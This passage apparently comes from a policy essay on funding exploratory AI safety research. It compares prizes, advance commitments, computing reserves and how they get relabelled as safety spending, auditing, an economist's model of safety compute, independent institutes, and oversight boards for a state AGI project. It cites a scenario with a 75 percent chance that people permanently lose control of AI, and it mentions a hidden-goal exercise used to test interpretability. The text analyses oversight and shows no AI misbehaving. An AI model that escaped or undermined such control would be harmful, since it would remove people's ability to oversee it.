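A lottery does not correct bias in the first screening. If the UK AI Security Institute had held a draw among its shortlisted applicants, the roughly 700 it had already turned down would still have been excluded. The draw also would not have used whatever the reviewers knew about which proposals were outstanding. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany addressed this second problem by letting a jury choose some projects and drawing others by lot from the remaining sound proposals.

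### Prizes and advance commitments

A prize pays for a result after someone achieves it. In an advance market commitment, a funder promises to pay an agreed price for a product that does not exist yet. Neither requires researchers to submit yearly reports, and they can fail as often as they can afford to. But the funder must define success at the start, so these designs do not remove the first link.

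In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied a century of prizes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England. The prizes attracted many more competitors and were associated with better patents. The link with patents was clearest when a fixed rotation decided which type of machine would compete, which makes it less likely that the society was choosing areas where inventors were already making progress. Nobody can yet test a claim to have understood a whole language model the way the society's judges could test a machine.

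The best-known advance commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcal disease. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards buying vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers have since supplied enough for well over 100 million children. Companies already sold a vaccine of this kind in rich countries, so the pledge mostly paid them to adapt it and build production capacity. The outcome is encouraging for the last stage of development, although there was no control group, and it provides little evidence about exploration.

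The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes both tools for AI, along with tax credits and fast, flexible grants. The policy memo asks the government to make interpretability a "strategic priority" in the national plan for AI research. The budget office could then tell agencies to align their funding requests with the plan, and Congress would decide how much to provide. Agencies would also sign research agreements with companies and interpretability groups to fix weaknesses that security testers had found. When buying AI for high-stakes uses, agencies would prefer systems that people can interpret and count a lack of understanding as part of the price.

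The last proposal could create steady demand, because a company that sells to the government would earn money from understanding its models. But an agency would need a way to rank rival systems by interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that this is currently difficult and that standard metrics may be premature. Chanin's audit of interpretability benchmarks supports that caution, because a prize based on one of the bad tests could have gone to the wrong team. The hidden-goal exercise would be a better basis for a prize, because the judges know the right answer.

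Prizes also favour people who already have money. A team with a one-in-ten chance of winning $10 million would win $1 million on average, but it has to pay for chips and salaries first and will probably get nothing back. A large AI company can take that risk more easily than a university group. Grants would therefore still have to pay for most early exploration.

### A reserve of computing power

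A funder can set aside a share of its money or computing power that only exploratory safety research may use. Managers may still prefer benchmark gains, but they cannot use the reserve to pursue them. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a related rule for companies. The government would require them to use a minimum percentage of their computing power to serve outside customers and another for safety research, ideally done openly. They could use the rest for capability work.

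Suppose a state programme has 100 units of computing power a year and reserves 20 for exploratory safety research. Another 17 go to safety work that every release needs, such as testing models and training them to refuse harmful requests. The remaining 63 go to training new models. A committee reviews each part of the programme every year.

At the first review, the exploratory teams have little to show, while the testing team has a full set of scores. The testing team's manager points out that testing is safety work and asks to charge 6 units of it to the reserve. The committee agrees, and more requests follow.

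| Year | Exploratory research in the reserve | Release work in the reserve | Release work outside it | Training new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 17 | 63 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 11 | 69 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 75 |
| 4 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 80 |

Each year the programme truthfully reports that its 20 percent reserve went to safety, because testing a model before release is safety work. But exploratory research has fallen from 20 units to 3, and total safety work from 37 to 20. The 17 units that safety lost now go to training runs.

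The reserve protects exploratory teams from managers elsewhere in the programme, but the person in charge of it still has to show results at each yearly review. The committee could instead use the yearly review only to check that exploratory teams had used the reserve, and about every four years judge what they had learned.

A research group with a half-formed question may need more people before it needs more computing power. If its unused computing allocation expires in December, the manager will look for something to run, and routine tests are always available. Letting teams save their allocation for later years would remove the incentive to use it up.

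### Auditing the reserve

An auditor who examined only the reserve could miss the change, because all 20 units went to something that people call safety. She should examine the accounts for all 100 units, where she can see that release work takes 17 units every year but the part charged to the reserve rises from 0 to 17. She can do this without judging any of the research, provided that the programme recorded how it used its computing power before the reserve began.

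The auditor can also check individual jobs by asking whether the programme would have had to run them to release its next model. If so, the release budget should pay for them. Each team could write down a job's purpose before running it, and outside specialists could read a random sample. In the second year, 70 percent of the reserve is still exploratory. If the auditor draws ten jobs, with larger jobs more likely to be picked, the chance that all ten are exploratory is about 0.7¹⁰, or 3 percent, so even a small sample would probably reveal the problem.

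Recording how long jobs wait to run would also help, since a reserve made up of old chips and unpopular hours is worth less than its share suggests. Recording who later uses the results would help too, because a method developed as safety research may mainly help to train stronger models. None of these checks settles honest disagreements, such as how to classify a new test that also reveals something unexpected about a model.

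Companies do not yet seem to keep the records that such an audit would need. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing power goes to safety, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that this estimate rests on best-effort labels for a single week. The company also says it plans its computing power as a total, not by individual job.

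Publications are a poor measure of how much safety research a lab does. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a forum post, reports a clear fall in the safety share of Anthropic's publications, but notes that the real share may not have changed, because product teams may have begun to publish more.

### Gan's model of safety compute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks who should give up computing power, and when, if a regulator wants more of it for safety. Gan's model describes one company and does not calculate an ideal share. The company initially uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and the total doubles every six months. At full speed, the company needs 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts, and Gan assumes a 75 percent chance that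 people permanently lose control of AI along the way, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project.

Half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power. The rest grows with the square root of the safety share, s:

learning = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

An exploratory share of 5 percent produces 1 unit of learning and a share of 20 percent produces 1.5, so quadrupling the share increases learning by 50 percent. In the relabelled programme, only 3 percent was still exploratory in the fourth year. If release work taught nobody anything new, learning would be 0.89, less than a genuinely exploratory 5 percent would have produced.

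The regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long the company's progress is delayed. If customers lose 11.5 percent of service over the 18 months, the safety share can rise to 14.8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If the company does more of the safety research early, the chance falls to 51 percent for the same loss of service. In the best schedule Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of computing power, and its share returns to 5 percent when capability is halfway to its final level. Early research helps more because its findings reduce all later risk, and because customers lose less while the company has fewer computers and weaker models. When the starting risk is 25 percent, early research lowers it to 14 percent.

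Where the computing power for extra safety work should come from depends on how much customers could use once capability research ends and frees its share. If they could use more than 63.5 percent of the total, they would lose a lot from any delay, so taking the extra safety share from them at the start does less harm. If they could use less, capability research should also give up some of its share. The answer changes when research takes more than 64 percent of computing power. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing power went to things other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety work there should come from slowing capability research. However, the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

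Gan's most relevant result for a reserve comes from a model in which the regulator chose a fixed share before knowing how productive safety research would be. In the ten versions where safety work did not also advance capability, the resulting risk was within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with a fixed share. Where safety work did advance capability, the gap reached 5.9 points with the same limit on customers' losses. Knowing about this side effect in advance would have closed the gap, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not have.

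On these assumptions, a funder gains more from checking whether its safety work also advances capability than from measuring how productive that work is. This favours auditing the reserve over demanding yearly results. But Gan assumes the regulator can already see how the company uses its computing power and can enforce the split. The risk figures also come from one invented scenario, and the model treats all safety research alike, so it cannot show how much of a reserve should be exploratory.

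### Independent institutes

An independent institute receives money for several years at once, employs its own researchers and lets its director decide what they study. Officials may still want quick results, but they cannot act on that every year. This weakens the fourth link, since yearly budgets and many overseers are the main reasons to expect more bias in a state than in a company.

The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge is the usual example of funding that protects research without yearly results. Britain's Medical Research Council funds it and reviews it about every five years, and its scientists have won around a dozen Nobel Prizes. One of them, Max Perutz, began studying the structure of haemoglobin in 1937 and solved it in 1959. But one very successful laboratory is weak evidence that the funding design caused the success. Nobody has assigned budgets to institutes at random,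 and people rarely write histories of the less successful ones.

Independence has limits even when a law protects it. Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA during its first ten years, and its managers were free to cancel work they no longer believed in, but the agency still depends on government spending decisions. An institute can also drift from its purpose or become loyal to one method. Companies own the most capable models and could refuse to let a safety institute's researchers study them.

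Some proposals call for a large programme instead of a new institute. In his congressional testimony, *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* (2023), Caleb Watney suggested an interpretability effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, which studies innovation policy. His other priorities were defensive cybersecurity, better benchmarks and machine learning that protects private data. Like Trout, he thought companies invest too little in understanding their models.

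The genome has about three billion letters, so officials could follow progress by counting how many the scientists had read. Interpretability has no agreed unit and no known end, and Watney acknowledged that the comparison with the genome was imperfect. An interpretability programme of that size would need many years of funding, and its managers might choose something countable, such as labelled dictionary entries, just to show progress.

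Watney also suggested giving academics access to public computers and adding industry experts to review panels. Two agencies had recently gained the power to write more flexible contracts, but he warned that agencies often hesitate to use such freedom unless Congress pushes them. No trials supported his proposals. His institute has since turned to preparing for a time when AI systems do much of the research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes 23 recommendations.

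### Safety rules inside a state project

A government that built advanced AI itself would have to protect exploratory research within the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on expert interviews to design safeguards for a US government effort to build AI that matches people at every mental task. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should attempt it.

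Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to safety, because nobody knows which will succeed. The teams would share results regularly and could merge if one approach looked especially promising. This guards against the loss of variety that a single national employer could cause. But she does not reserve computing power for the teams or give them budgets for several years, so a director could formally keep every team while denying resources to those with nothing to report.

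Her strongest protection for research is indirect. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each major step, such as starting a large training run or using a new model inside the project. Before each step, the technical teams would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe enough. The case could rest on a thorough understanding of the model's internal workings or on a mathematical proof. As at the nuclear weapons laboratories, the project's leaders would then have a reason to fund research aimed at understanding, even in a year when it had produced no scores.

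Separate audit and risk teams would check the project's methods and estimate the danger at each step. The auditors could also check any computing reserve the project had. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the audit team would need specialist knowledge that the government's ordinary auditors probably lack.

The board would constrain the project only if it was willing to refuse approval. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that researchers cannot yet write complete safety cases for much more advanced models, and she expects the project to need pauses. A president who believed a rival country was close behind would press the board to accept weaker evidence, such as good test scores. The rule would also favour research that might help with the next approval. A team whose idea needed ten years would still need someone willing to fund it.
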